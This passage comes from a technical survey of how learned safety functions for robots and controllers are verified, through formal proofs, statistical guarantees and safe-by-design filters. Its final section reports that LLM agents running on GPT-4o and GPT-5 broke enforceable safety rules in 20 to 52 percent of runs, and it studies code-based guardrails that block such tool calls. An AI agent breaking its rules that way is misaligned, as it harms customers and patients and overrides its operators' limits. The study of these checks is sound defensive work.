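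| Neurons in the hidden layers | Time with linear bounds | Regions examined | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.66 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.83 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25.4 s | 25,446 | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.86 s | 4,608 | no result |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | no result |

Where both methods finished, the linear bounds were more than 300 times faster. How hard a network is to verify depends only partly on its size. The largest network in the table, with about 66,000 weights, needed 9,142 regions, while one with roughly 4,000 weights needed three million. Most of the splitting happened where the barrier function or its condition was close to zero, because loose bounds are good enough everywhere else.

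A successful check proves the barrier condition at every state with $h \ge 0$, if the equations of motion are right. It does not measure how large the certified region is. A network that outputs −1 everywhere passes the check because it classifies no state as safe. The original labels are useful again here because they can be used to measure how many truly safe states the certified network classifies as unsafe.

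### Making the proof part of the training

In the counterexample loop, the network is trained only on individual states, and the proof comes afterwards. According to Li and colleagues, such loops typically need specially designed starting weights, and the final network may still be hard to verify. They recommend *certified training*, which uses the verifier's bounds as the training objective. The bounds consist of ordinary sums and products, so training can follow their gradients as with any other loss. For a flying robot modelled in two dimensions, a network trained this way was five times faster to verify than one from the counterexample loop.

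Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) removed the separate proof in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*. Their certificate $B$ must be positive on all unsafe states, zero or negative on all starting states, and falling wherever it equals zero. (The signs are the reverse of those for $h$.) A run that starts where $B$ is zero or negative can then never enter the unsafe states. The condition on the starting states also rules out a trivial solution like the constant −1 above.

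Instead of single states, the method passes whole sets of states through the network and computes an enclosure of all possible outputs. If $\underline{y}$ is the lower end of the enclosure for the unsafe states, the loss for the first condition is

$$\max(0,\ \epsilon-\underline{y})$$

with a small positive $\epsilon$. When this loss is zero, every unsafe state has a positive output, including all those that nobody sampled. The other two conditions have losses of the same kind. The third is the most laborious, because the states where $B$ equals zero move whenever the weights change. In every training step the method therefore splits the state space again and discards the pieces that provably contain no zero. Once the total loss reaches zero, training stops and the network is proved.

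On 13 benchmarks with two to nine state variables, this took between 0.5 and 19 seconds on average and succeeded from all ten random starting points. FOSSIL, a tool that uses the counterexample loop, succeeded in only 70% of runs on a linear system with six variables and 80% on one with eight. On the larger system it took 48 seconds on average, compared with one second for set-based training. FOSSIL was faster on some small systems, including one with two variables where it took 0.1 seconds and set-based training took 19.

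The perfect success rate depends on choosing the right network for each system. In a separate comparison, Kranzlmüller and colleagues tried three network designs on three of the benchmarks, with four settings each. The simplest design never succeeded on the system with exponential terms within 10,000 rounds of training. The deepest design reached a 90% success rate on that system with one setting, but at most 50% on a linear system that the simplest design solved every time. A loss that stays above zero may mean that the network is too simple, the enclosures are too loose or training got stuck, so it does not show that the system is unsafe.

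The systems in this study also have no free control input and move according to a fixed law, so the certificate proves that a finished design is safe but does not directly provide a filter that corrects another controller. The conditions on $B$ entirely replace the verified labels used before.

### Taking the specification from an existing proof

Sometimes engineers already have a safety proof for a whole class of controllers, and they can reuse it for a network that imitates one of them. *Differential dynamic logic* is a formal language for such proofs, covering systems that combine a controller's separate decisions with continuous motion. For the braking vehicle, let the controller choose a braking rate $a$ between 0 and 2 m/s² every $\tau = 0.1$ seconds. The vehicle is safe for good if every choice satisfies

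$$p - v\tau + \tfrac12 a\tau^2\ \ge\ \frac{(v-a\tau)^2}{4}.$$

The left side is the distance that remains at the next decision, and the right side is the braking distance at that moment. Full braking satisfies the inequality in every state with $p \ge v^2/4$, so the controller always has at least one permitted choice.

The network's specification requires its braking rate to satisfy this inequality in every state with $p \ge v^2/4$. At 4 m/s, the network may do anything at 4.4 m or farther, must brake at about 1 m/s² or more at 4.2 m, and must brake fully at 4 m. The verifier checks a single decision without simulating the vehicle. The logical proof then extends the result from one decision to a run of any length.

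In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer established the general result that proving a network meets the derived specification also proves the whole system safe for unlimited time. Such specifications contain squares and products, but most fast network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so the researchers built a tool that breaks a polynomial condition into linear queries. On networks for vertical aircraft collision avoidance, the tool proved some scenarios safe and mapped the regions of failure in others.

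This approach preserves more of the original guarantee than any other in this group because it keeps the old proof and only one assumption about the controller needs checking. But it requires an existing proof, and that proof's model of the vehicle still has to be right.

Chip designers can divide the work in a similar way. In *Neural Model Checking* (2024), Giacobbe, Kroening, Pal and Tautschnig trained networks on random runs of circuit designs. Each network assigns a number to every state of a circuit. As the circuit runs, this number must never rise, and it must fall each time an event occurs that should eventually stop recurring. Since the number cannot fall forever, the event must eventually stop. A solver then checks these conditions for all states, so the random runs serve only to find a good candidate network.

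### How large a network verifiers can handle

The main objection to re-verification is scale. The yearly competition for verifiers shows what researchers attempt. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists benchmarks with up to 138 million parameters, but the largest is an image classifier for which the tools only have to check small changes to individual images. The safety certificate benchmark uses networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six state variables, and a benchmark on the stability of a flying robot's controller uses a network with 275 parameters. These networks are so much smaller because a certificate has to hold in the entire state space, not just near a few examples.

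Even checks around single images do not always finish. For a new benchmark, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers that had gone through certified training, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of 60,000 checks, 2,994 ran out of time, including 14% of those for one network. These unfinished checks used 35 days of computing without giving a verdict.

Defenders of re-verification reply that many controllers don't need large networks. Phan and colleagues' classifiers, for instance, were smaller than any network Vertovec and colleagues verified. Verification tools have also become faster. Some of the original checks on a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks took days or never finished, whereas the 2026 competition allowed about two minutes for each.

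The reply is convincing for a fixed system with a few state variables. It is less convincing for the robots that first made learned safety functions attractive, because their networks also take the layout of the obstacles as input. If a network reads 100 distance measurements, splitting the range of each once produces about $10^{30}$ regions. This is a worst case, since verifiers split only where they have to, but none of the certificates described above has close to 100 inputs. Even a small classifier may not be verifiable. If it only outputs "safe" or "dangerous", there is no equation or barrier condition to check unless its designers train it to satisfy one.

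A new proof also depends on the verifier being correct. The verifier competition gives 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and it includes test problems whose answers the organisers already know. The runner-up in 2026 was a verifier that researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant, which makes such tests more important. Rounding in the network's arithmetic can cause further errors. The proof applies only to one exact set of weights, so any retraining requires a new proof.

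Some competing tools offer weaker results for networks that these methods cannot handle. A method added to NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, uses conformal prediction. It handles large networks and many inputs better, but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

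## The view that a statistical guarantee survives

Random testing works on networks of any size, including those that no verifier can handle. A third group of researchers therefore gives up the claim that a property holds in every state and instead bounds how often it can fail. They guarantee that the *violation rate*, the fraction of states drawn from a distribution $D$ in which the property fails, is at most $\varepsilon$. The *confidence* in this bound is $1-\beta$, which means that a network with a violation rate above $\varepsilon$ would pass the test with probability at most $\beta$.

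Unlike a measured accuracy, such a bound allows for luck in the choice of samples. Phan and colleagues' sequential test already did this for a fixed limit on the false-safe rate. Later methods calculate the lowest limit the samples support, and some also adjust the student until that limit is low enough.

### How many samples a guarantee needs

Suppose that a network's true failure rate is above $\varepsilon$. A random sample then passes with a probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and $N$ independent samples all pass with a probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. To keep the chance of being misled at or below $\beta$, engineers choose $N$ so that

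$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \beta,\qquad\text{or}\qquad N\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{-\ln(1-\varepsilon)}\ \approx\ \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\beta = 10^{-6}$, this gives 13,809 samples without a failure. At one second per exact label, a computer can label them in just under four hours. Raising the confidence by lowering $\beta$ to $10^{-12}$ only doubles the number of samples, while lowering the violation rate $\varepsilon$ to $0.0001$ takes ten times as many.

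The formula does not depend on the size of the network or the number of state variables. A proof that uses a grid of test points can need $10^{10}$ points in six dimensions, while the statistical test needs 13,809 samples whether there are two dimensions or two hundred.

A good network may still fail on a few samples. If $k$ of the $N$ samples fail, the bound is the value of $\varepsilon$ at which

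$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\,\varepsilon^{i}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} = \beta.$$

The left side is the chance of seeing at most $k$ failures when the true rate is exactly $\varepsilon$. With $k=0$ it reduces to $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Five failures among 13,809 samples raise the bound from 0.1% to about 0.18%, although the observed rate is 0.036%. Keeping the bound at 0.1% while allowing five failures takes about 25,400 samples.

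Engineers must not have used the samples to train the network or choose its threshold. If they try twenty networks on the same test and keep one that passes, the chance of being misled can be twenty times as high. They can compensate by dividing $\beta$ by twenty beforehand, which requires few extra samples.

### Shrinking a learned safe set until it passes

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, applied the binomial formula to learned value functions. Their networks came from DeepReach, a program that trains on the value function's inequality instead of on labels. If such a network were exact, every state with a positive output would be safe. To allow for errors, the method accepts only states whose output reaches a margin $m$:

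$$S_m = \{x : V_\theta(x) \ge m\}.$$

It then draws random states from $S_m$ and simulates a complete run from each, using the network's own controls. A run without a failure shows that a safe way of acting exists from that state. A failed run counts against the set even if a better controller could have avoided the failure, so the test is conservative. Raising $m$ shrinks the set and usually removes failing states, so engineers can look for the largest set whose $\varepsilon$ is low enough.

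An earlier method by the same researchers required a set with no failing samples, so one badly misjudged state with a high output could force the margin up and exclude many safe states. Allowing some failures made a large difference for three simulated cars that drive at constant speed and can only steer, a system with nine state variables. The certified volume rose from 0.56 to 0.81, and $\varepsilon$ rose from 0.001% to 0.026%. Lin and Bansal describe this as a small decrease in safety, from 99.999% to 99.974%. It is also a 26-fold increase in the permitted failure rate, with 45% more volume.

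In one of their tests, 731 of 3,684,118 samples failed, which gives a violation rate of at most 0.021% at 90% confidence. Raising the confidence until $\beta$ is $10^{-16}$, the value they used in most of their work, increases the bound only to about 0.027%. A $\beta$ this small also makes it possible to try many margins, because even after a million attempts the chance of being misled would be at most $10^{-10}$.

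When too many samples fail, shrinking the set is wasteful, and correcting the network is better. The researchers retrained it on the outcomes of simulated runs, giving errors on the cautious side a thousandth of the usual weight. They then tested the result for a violation rate of at most 0.01%. Retraining increased the certified volume by 2.3% for the cars and by 9.6% for a rocket with six state variables that had to reach a landing zone. When the rocket also had to avoid no-go zones, no part of the original set passed at that level, but the retrained network yielded a volume of 0.19.

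Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, run a similar test while a simulated drone races an opponent. If the drone leaves the region certified so far, the program places a ball at the nearest point on that region's edge and simulates runs from random states inside the ball. If any run fails, the program shrinks the ball to exclude the failing states and draws a new batch. It stops when a batch of 158 contains no failures, and the drone follows its learned controller only if it is inside the final ball. This step took 47 ms on average, within the 100 ms control interval. The test trades a strong guarantee for speed, using $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$.

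The repeated attempts also raise the chance that a bad ball passes by luck. Smith and colleagues count the earlier batches as construction and only the last batch as the test, and leave a guarantee for the whole procedure to future work. Their bounds apply to states drawn at random from the ball, which may differ from the states the drone reaches in flight.

### Conformal prediction

The binomial test accepts or rejects a finished student. *Conformal prediction* uses a similar sample to work out how much to correct the student's outputs. In its usual form, *split* conformal prediction, engineers set aside $K$ labelled examples for calibration and give each one a score that is high when the student is badly wrong. They choose an error rate $\alpha$ and take as their threshold $\hat q$ the score with rank $\lceil (K+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the smallest. For a new example,

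$$P\big(s_{\text{new}} \le \hat q\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha.$$

For the braking vehicle, the score can be the amount by which the student's output exceeds the true value. Suppose engineers collect 999 scores and choose an error rate of 1%. The threshold is the 990th smallest score, say 0.15. A new state brings the total to 1,000 scores, and its score is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance that it is among the ten largest is 1%. If the engineers subtract 0.15 from every output, the student overestimates the value in at most 1% of new states. The grid proof gave a margin of 0.12 that worked for every state, but it required 400,000 labels and a limit on the network's slope.

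The argument depends on *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the examples is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but successive states of a moving vehicle are not, because each depends on the one before. If the vehicle begins to encounter states unlike those in the calibration set, the new score is no longer equally likely to take each rank, and the guarantee no longer holds. Some newer methods therefore adjust the threshold during use.

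The 1% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. With 999 examples, about 7% of these sets would give a true error rate above 1.5%. A guarantee for the particular set in use needs a confidence $1-\beta$, which gives it the same form as the binomial bound.

Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, compared the two approaches and found a mistake in the earlier work. Lin and Bansal had also derived their formula from conformal prediction, using an error rate calculated from the number of failures they observed, but the conformal theorem requires engineers to fix this rate before they see the data. A valid version has to hold for every possible number of failures at once, which makes the bound looser. For a chaotic oscillator and 1,500 test samples, the average bound was 2.26%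 with the binomial formula and 2.80% with the repaired conformal one. The results for the cars and the rocket do not depend on the faulty derivation, because the binomial formula is valid for any fixed set and fresh samples. Dietrich and colleagues recommend the binomial formula for most such tests.

### Monitors that abstain

Conformal prediction can also show which individual verdicts to distrust. In *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021) added it to classifiers like those of Phan and colleagues, but gave the networks only noisy and incomplete measurements. The monitor for a helicopter with 28 state variables, for example, received only the altitude.

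For each new input, the monitor scores both possible labels. A label's score is one minus the likelihood that the network assigns to it. For example, if the network gives "dangerous" a likelihood of 0.03, the score is 0.97. If only 2% of the calibration examples have true labels with scores that high, the monitor rules out "dangerous", because 2% is below the allowed error rate of 5%. If only "safe" remains, that is the verdict. If both labels remain, the input is ambiguous, and if neither does, it is unlike the calibration data. Across the benchmarks, the set of remaining labels contained the true one in close to the guaranteed 95% of cases.

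The researchers trained a second, simple classifier on these percentages to decide when to abstain. The better of their two designs, which first reconstructs the system's state from the measurements, was right on more than 98% of inputs on five of the six benchmarks. On the sixth, a model of a spiking neuron, false alarms alone made up more than 2% of its verdicts. This design rejected about 9% of its verdicts on average, including nearly all the wrong ones on most benchmarks. The other design rejected about 11%.

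An inverted pendulum was a harder case because the monitor could measure only its energy. On 10,000 test inputs, the better design made 91 false-safe errors and rejected 81 of them, while rejecting 10% of all verdicts. The remaining 10 errors, one per thousand inputs, were dangerous cases with an accepted "safe" verdict. The other design accepted only seven false-safe errors but rejected 27% of all verdicts. These accepted errors do not contradict the 95% guarantee, which covers the set of remaining labels and not the decision to abstain.

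The 5% is a share of all inputs, like Phan and colleagues' false-safe rates, so a monitor can stay within it and still be wrong about most dangerous states if these are rare. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023), in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*, describe a remedy that compares each possible label only with calibration examples that have the same label. The 5% limit then applies to dangerous states separately. This requires enough dangerous calibration examples, because only they are used to set the threshold for the dangerous label.

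Retraining on the rejected inputs reduced the average rejection rate to 6% for the better design and 8% for the other. It also changed the distribution of the calibration data, so the theoretical guarantee no longer applied, although the measured coverage rose. Cairoli and colleagues also tested the monitor on overlapping measurements from continuous runs. These measurements are not exchangeable, but coverage was still close to the nominal level. The monitor performed well in both cases, but the theorem no longer provides a reason to expect the same on another system.

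### Testing whole runs

A filter can pass a test on single states and still fail in every run. The student whose output is 0.2 too high everywhere gets just under 1% of its verdicts wrong, so it can pass a test for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, but its filter always brakes too late to avoid the wall.

Engineers can avoid this by treating each complete run as one sample. They draw a starting state, let the finished system drive with its filter switched on, and record only whether the run ended safely. Runs from independently drawn starting states are exchangeable, even though the states within one run depend on each other. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) uses this to apply conformal prediction to closed-loop runs. In the wall example, such a test would reveal the late braking within the first few runs.

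Any change to the filter requires a new test, because it changes which states the system reaches. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) describes a method that first uses conformal prediction to set how early a learned safety controller takes over from the ordinary one. An earlier takeover leads to different states from those in the calibration data, so the method then tests the complete system under the resulting distribution.

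Counting all failed runs together can make a filter needlessly cautious when the filter isn't the cause of some failures. For example, a car may occasionally make a wrong inference about what a pedestrian will do, and a stricter filter is an inefficient remedy for that. The method in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) certifies and uses the filter only where the inference should be reliable. In a simulation with one vehicle and one pedestrian, the resulting filter rejected fewer actions than one based on standard conformal prediction. The certificate does not apply where the inference is unreliable, so the car needs other protection there.

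### A small probability can be a large region

The main criticism of statistical guarantees is that they measure how probable errors are, but not how large they are or where they occur. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, studied this for *forward reachable sets*, which contain every state a system can be in after time $T$ when it starts in a given set. Engineers can estimate such a set by simulating many runs and recording where they end.

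Suppose a robot's runs end at points spread evenly over a disc with a radius of 10 m and a passage, 3 m long and 10 cm wide, that leads out of it. The passage makes up less than 0.1% of the total area, so an estimate that omits it satisfies $\varepsilon = 0.001$. But the robot can still end up 3 m outside the estimated set, perhaps where people are standing.

Liu and colleagues therefore measure errors by the *Hausdorff distance*, the greatest distance from any point of one set to the nearest point of the other. A bound on probability does not limit this distance unless every small neighbourhood in the reachable set has some minimum probability. This condition follows from their assumptions that the starting set has no thin spikes, the sampling density is at least a fraction $\rho$ of the uniform density, and the distance between two runs grows by a factor of at most $e^{LT}$.

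Let $n$ be the number of state variables, $R$ the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set, and $r$ the permitted error. To end within $r$ of a given endpoint, it is enough to start within $e^{-LT}r$ of the state that leads there. This gives each such neighbourhood a probability of at least

$$\rho\,2^{-n}e^{-nLT}\left(\frac{r}{R}\right)^n.$$

The proof then covers the reachable set with balls of radius $r/2$. If every ball contains a sampled endpoint, no reachable state is more than $r$ away from one. With probability at least $1-\beta$, this happens if

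$$N\ \ge\ \frac{2^{2n}e^{nLT}R^n}{\rho\,r^n}\left[\ln\frac{2^{3n}e^{nLT}R^n}{r^n}+\ln\frac1\beta\right].$$

Every place the system can reach is then within $r$ of the estimate. The estimate may also include places the system cannot reach, depending on how engineers fill the gaps between the samples.

The second theorem gives a lower limit for every possible method of estimation. For small enough $r$, if

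$$N\ <\ \frac{e^{nLT}R^n}{2^{n+1}r^n}\,\ln\frac{1}{2\beta},$$

then for any method there is a system satisfying the assumptions on which its error exceeds $r$ with a probability above $\beta$. With $R=1$, $r=0.1$, $LT=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, the limit is about 210 samples for two state variables, 7.3 million for six and 46 trillion for twelve. Doubling the time horizon multiplies the six-variable figure by about 400.

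The proof constructs two starting sets that are almost impossible to tell apart. Each is a ball with a small round hole, but the holes are in different places. The system moves everything straight outwards, so all distances grow by a factor of $e^{LT}$ and each hole ends up with a radius slightly above $2r$. The centre of one set's hole belongs to the other set, so the two reachable sets are more than $2r$ apart. A method accurate to within $r$ on both could therefore be used to tell which set the samples came from.

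But a sample from one set rules out the other only if it falls in the other set's hole. In the six-variable example, that happens about once in 6.3 million samples. Until then, the data fit both sets equally well, and the method's output must be wrong for at least one of them.

The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate as $r$ shrinks, up to a logarithmic factor, but their constants are far apart. In the six-variable example with uniform sampling, the upper bound is 58 trillion samples, eight million times the lower bound. The theorems therefore show how quickly the problem gets harder but give little guidance on how many samples are needed for a particular robot.

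Simulated robot arms showed the same tendency. For an arm with two links (four state variables), the fitted error curves imply that halving the error takes about 12 times as many samples. With four links (eight state variables), it takes 65 times as many. Choosing the starting states adaptively, to push the endpoints into unexplored areas, reduced these factors to about 7 and 23.

### How far the criticism carries over

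The lower bound is consistent with the binomial formula because the two apply to different problems. Liu and colleagues ask for the shape of an unknown set. Lin and Bansal ask only what share of a fixed set fails, which takes much less information to answer, so 13,809 samples are enough in any number of dimensions.

The theorem also applies only to independent samples and to methods that see only the endpoints. Its bound therefore doesn't apply to grid solvers and network verifiers, which use the equations of motion, or to adaptive sampling, which breaks the independence. The theorem covers systems that follow a fixed law, including a robot with a fixed controller, but not the set of all states that some choice of controls could reach. It describes the worst case. Liu and colleagues note that a particular system's runs may spread much less than the assumptions allow, in which case it needs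 far fewer samples.

The criticism still affects how to read a certified safe set, because a violation rate that sounds negligible can leave room for a wide connected region in which the student is always wrong. Suppose the failing states form a single box that spans the same fraction of each variable's range. With two variables, a box that fills 0.01% of the volume spans 1% of each range. With nine variables, as in the three-car system, it spans 36% of each. The test gives no evidence that the failures form such a box, but the bound permits it.

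Defenders of statistical guarantees reply that the shape of this region often does not matter, because a regulator or an operator usually wants to know how often missions fail. Civil-aviation rules, for example, aim for fewer than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. If engineers draw starting states as real missions would and simulate each mission to its end with the complete system, $\varepsilon$ bounds the rate at which missions fail. Unlike the number of false-safe verdicts per hour, this bound can be interpreted without assumptions about how errors cluster within a mission.

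The reply is sound, and it makes the numbers easy to judge. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, a fleet that completes 2,000 missions a day could average one failure every five days, which most operators would find too frequent. The drone's bound of 0.1 would allow the same fleet 200 failures a day. Demonstrating the aviation rate with 95% confidence would take three billion simulated flight hours without a failure, and the simulator would have to be accurate enough for the result to be meaningful.

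A rate per mission is still an average over everyone the robots meet. Suppose one mission in 20,000 passes a particular loading ramp and the robot fails there every time. The fleet satisfies the bound of 0.0001, but the bound doesn't protect the people who work at the ramp. It uses only the number of failures, not their locations. A large test would probably include a few failures at the ramp, and engineers could find it by looking at where they happened.

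## The view that design and run-time checks should make the network's errors harmless

A fourth group of researchers tries to protect people like those at the loading ramp by designing the system so that its safety does not depend on the network being right. Some limit what the network's output can do, and others put a reliable check between the output and the action. The network may make as many errors as before, but they should waste time or space instead of causing accidents.

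### Subtracting a learned correction from a measured distance

Since a value function never exceeds the present distance to failure, Derajić has the network learn only the difference between the two:

$$V_\theta(x) = c(x) - r_\theta(x),\qquad r_\theta(x)\ge 0.$$

The distance $c(x)$ comes directly from the robot's obstacle map, and the form of the network's last layer keeps the correction $r_\theta$ from going negative. Derajić uses smoothed versions of the ReLU in that layer. A plain ReLU would also prevent negative values, but its slope is zero wherever its output is zero, which can stall training.

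For the braking vehicle, $c$ is the distance $p$ to the wall and the exact correction is the braking distance $v^2/4$. Inside the wall, $p$ is negative and stays negative whatever the network subtracts, so no set of weights, even a random one, can make such a state "safe". The network also has less to learn, because the map already supplies the shape of the obstacles.

The design does not rule out errors about states where a collision is unavoidable but has not yet happened. At 3.9 m and 4 m/s, the correction should be 4, and a network that outputs 3.8 gives the state a value of +0.1. The design guarantees only that $V_\theta$ is at most $c$, but safety requires it to be at most the true value $V$. If the network always output zero, the student would be a plain distance check, and the filter would let the vehicle drive into the wall at full speed.

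Still, all the remaining false-safe states lie between the wall and the braking curve. That strip is 4 m wide at 4 m/s, 25 cm at 1 m/s and 6 cm at 0.5 m/s. So even a very bad network can't do much damage at low speed, and no accuracy figure is enough to guarantee this.

The guarantee covers only obstacles on the map. Derajić assumes that any obstacle the sensors have missed is far enough away for the robot to avoid it once it comes into view. A new map can also shrink the safe set, which may leave the robot outside it. When no permitted command satisfies the barrier condition, a filter must still output a command, so Derajić's filters allow a violation at a penalty. The proof of safety applies only while the violation is zero.

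### A margin for the worst error

Engineers can deal with doomed states by subtracting a proved worst-case error from the student's output, such as the 0.12 calculated from the grid of test points for the braking vehicle. This error only needs to cover overestimates, because underestimating the value by any amount endangers no one.

The average error is too small to use as a safety margin. Berner and colleagues' network had an average error of 0.0028 and a worst error of 0.19. If the braking vehicle's student had the same errors and engineers subtracted the average from its output, the result could still be 0.187 too high, and the vehicle would then hit the wall at about 0.87 m/s. Subtracting the largest error found in a test is better, but the student may make a larger error between the test points.

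A proved margin may have to be so large that it excludes many safe states. Solanki and colleagues' tightest bound was about half the depth of the region they studied. Subtracting a constant also leaves the student's slope unchanged, and if the slope is wrong, a barrier filter may still send the wrong command from a state that is truly safe. The system therefore needs a manoeuvre that works from every accepted state. For the vehicle, that manoeuvre is full braking, but there is no obvious equivalent for a drone among moving obstacles.

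### Letting the network choose the control

Rubies-Royo and colleagues use classifiers to choose the control, then compute the safety value by simulating the resulting run instead of taking it from a network. The method applies to systems in which the control enters the equations of motion linearly. In these systems, the best setting of each control input is always its minimum or maximum, so one yes-or-no classifier per input and time step is enough.

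Training starts at the last time step and works backwards. The algorithm draws random states, tries the minimum and the maximum of each input, simulates each choice to the end, and records which one did better. It trains the classifiers on these records and moves one step earlier, where the simulations use the classifiers it has already trained.

Let $\pi$ be the finished controller and $x_\pi(\tau)$ the run it produces from state $x$. In the notation of the braking example (Rubies-Royo and colleagues use the opposite sign and also require the system to reach a target), the simulated value satisfies

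$$V^{\pi}(x)=\min_{\tau}\,c(x_\pi(\tau))\ \le\ V(x),$$

because $V$ is the best result that any controller can achieve and $\pi$ is only one controller. At 5 m and 4 m/s the true value is 1. If a classifier wrongly lets the vehicle coast for a tenth of a second before braking, the vehicle loses 40 cm and the simulated value is 0.6. The error makes the result more cautious. A doomed state can never get a nonnegative value, since no controller can save it, and this is true of every state, whether or not it was in the training data.

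The bound is a guarantee only if the equations of motion are right, the simulation is accurate, and the real system can use the learned controller. There must also be no disturbance, such as wind, or engineers must know the worst possible one, for instance from a calculation by hand. If another set of classifiers has to learn the disturbance, it may learn a weak one, and a safe run in weak wind is little evidence that the system would be safe in strong wind.

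Rubies-Royo and colleagues saw this difference when they computed how far a quadrotor could stray from its planned path. The planner then enlarges all obstacles by that distance. In a model with six state variables, the regions they computed with the known worst disturbance contained the true regions, while those computed with a learned disturbance were close to the true regions but did not contain them. Their flight test used a controller from a seven-variable model with a learned disturbance, so there was no strict guarantee, although the quadrotor stayed well within the computed distance.

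Computing each value now requires a complete simulated run instead of a single pass through a network. On a problem with two state variables, training took 10 minutes, compared with 20 seconds for a grid solver. The method has an advantage with six or seven coupled variables, where training took about an hour and a grid solver would have run out of memory.

### Projecting the weights onto a proved family

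A controller can also be safe by construction if its weights must stay within a family that engineers have already proved safe. *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (Sun and Shoukry, 2021) uses the fact that a ReLU network is made up of linear pieces. On each piece, the vehicle's braking rate would follow a formula like $k_1p+k_2v+b$.

They divide the state space into cells and the possible coefficients of such formulas into boxes. For every cell and every box, a reachability tool computes an outer estimate of the states the system can reach in one time step. They then work backwards from the obstacles, marking a cell as unsafe if every box might lead from it to an obstacle or to a cell already marked unsafe. When there are no more cells to mark, each remaining cell has at least one box whose formulas all keep the system within the remaining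 cells.

Each remaining cell gets its own small network. After training, a projection step adjusts the network's output weights so that the coefficients of every linear piece in the cell lie in the safe box, while keeping the change in the outputs small. The hidden layers determine where the pieces are, so adjusting only the output layer does not move them, which makes the projection a linear program that standard software solves quickly. Sun and Shoukry proved that the combined controller never enters an obstacle from any remaining cell, whatever its training data. The proof covers the whole family, so engineers can retrain a network and project it again.

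For a simulated wheeled robot with three state variables, they used 552 cells and 160 boxes. The reachability analysis took a little over two minutes, and training with projection took about eight. They trained ordinary networks on the same data, with up to three hidden layers of 128 neurons, and found starting states from which each one steered the robot into a collision. The projected networks, with four hidden neurons per cell, did not cause a collision from those states.

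Sun and Shoukry guarantee only that the robot avoids obstacles. It may drive in circles forever without reaching its goal, so whether it reaches the goal still needs a separate check after training. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. On a simple linear system, going from two variables to ten raised the number of cells from 69 to 17,664 and the time to work out the connections between them from 0.7 seconds to 2.7 hours.

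### Checking every acceptance at run time

The network can also work alongside an exact checker instead of replacing it. The network first screens each proposed action, plan or proof step, and it may reject freely because a wrong rejection only makes the system less useful. Whatever it accepts goes to the checker, and the system acts only if the checker accepts it too. A false-safe error by the network then only wastes some checking time.

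If the network takes $t_n$ per proposal, the checker takes $t_c$, and the network rejects a share $\rho$ of the proposals, the average time is

$$t_n+(1-\rho)\,t_c.$$

With a 1 ms network, a 200 ms checker and a rejection rate of 40%, the average time is $1+0.6\times200=121$ ms, which is 39.5% less than checking everything. A rejection rate of 90% would reduce the average to 21 ms.

The 39.5% cut in average checking time overstates the benefit if the network rejects good proposals. Suppose 70 of every 100 proposals are good. Without the network, each good one takes $200/0.7\approx286$ ms of checking. If the network passes 60 proposals, 55 of them good, the time per good proposal falls to $121/0.55=220$ ms, a saving of 23%. A network that rejected 40% of the proposals at random would cut the average checking time by the same 39.5%, but it would pass only 42 good ones, and each would take 288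 ms, slightly longer than without the network.

The average also doesn't show that an accepted proposal now takes 201 ms. A vehicle at 4 m/s moves 80 cm in that time, and a safety filter that runs 200 times per second has 5 ms per decision. The arrangement is better suited to tasks that can wait, such as checking proofs, testing code or changing a database. Stopping a refund leaves the database unchanged, but a vehicle keeps moving when the checker stops a steering command, so a safe manoeuvre has to be ready to replace it.

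### Rules for what an AI agent may do

AI agents are language models that act by calling software tools, and most of their work can be delayed. Developers often have a second language model judge whether an action is acceptable, but that model is also a trained network that can be wrong. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) instead recommend "symbolic guardrails", which are checks in ordinary program code that run before each tool call.

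The researchers examined the safety and security requirements for three kinds of agents, which handled customer service, a car's voice controls and medical records. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. The share was 94% for the car, 82% for customer service and 60% for medical records. The test suite for medical records had no requirements, so the researchers had to generate them with language models. A simple check was enough for 95% of the 93, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it.

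The researchers then ran agents with and without such checks. The agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-5, which newer models now outperform, and had all the rules in their instructions in both cases.

| Tasks and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | Task success without checks | Task success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline service, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
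| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

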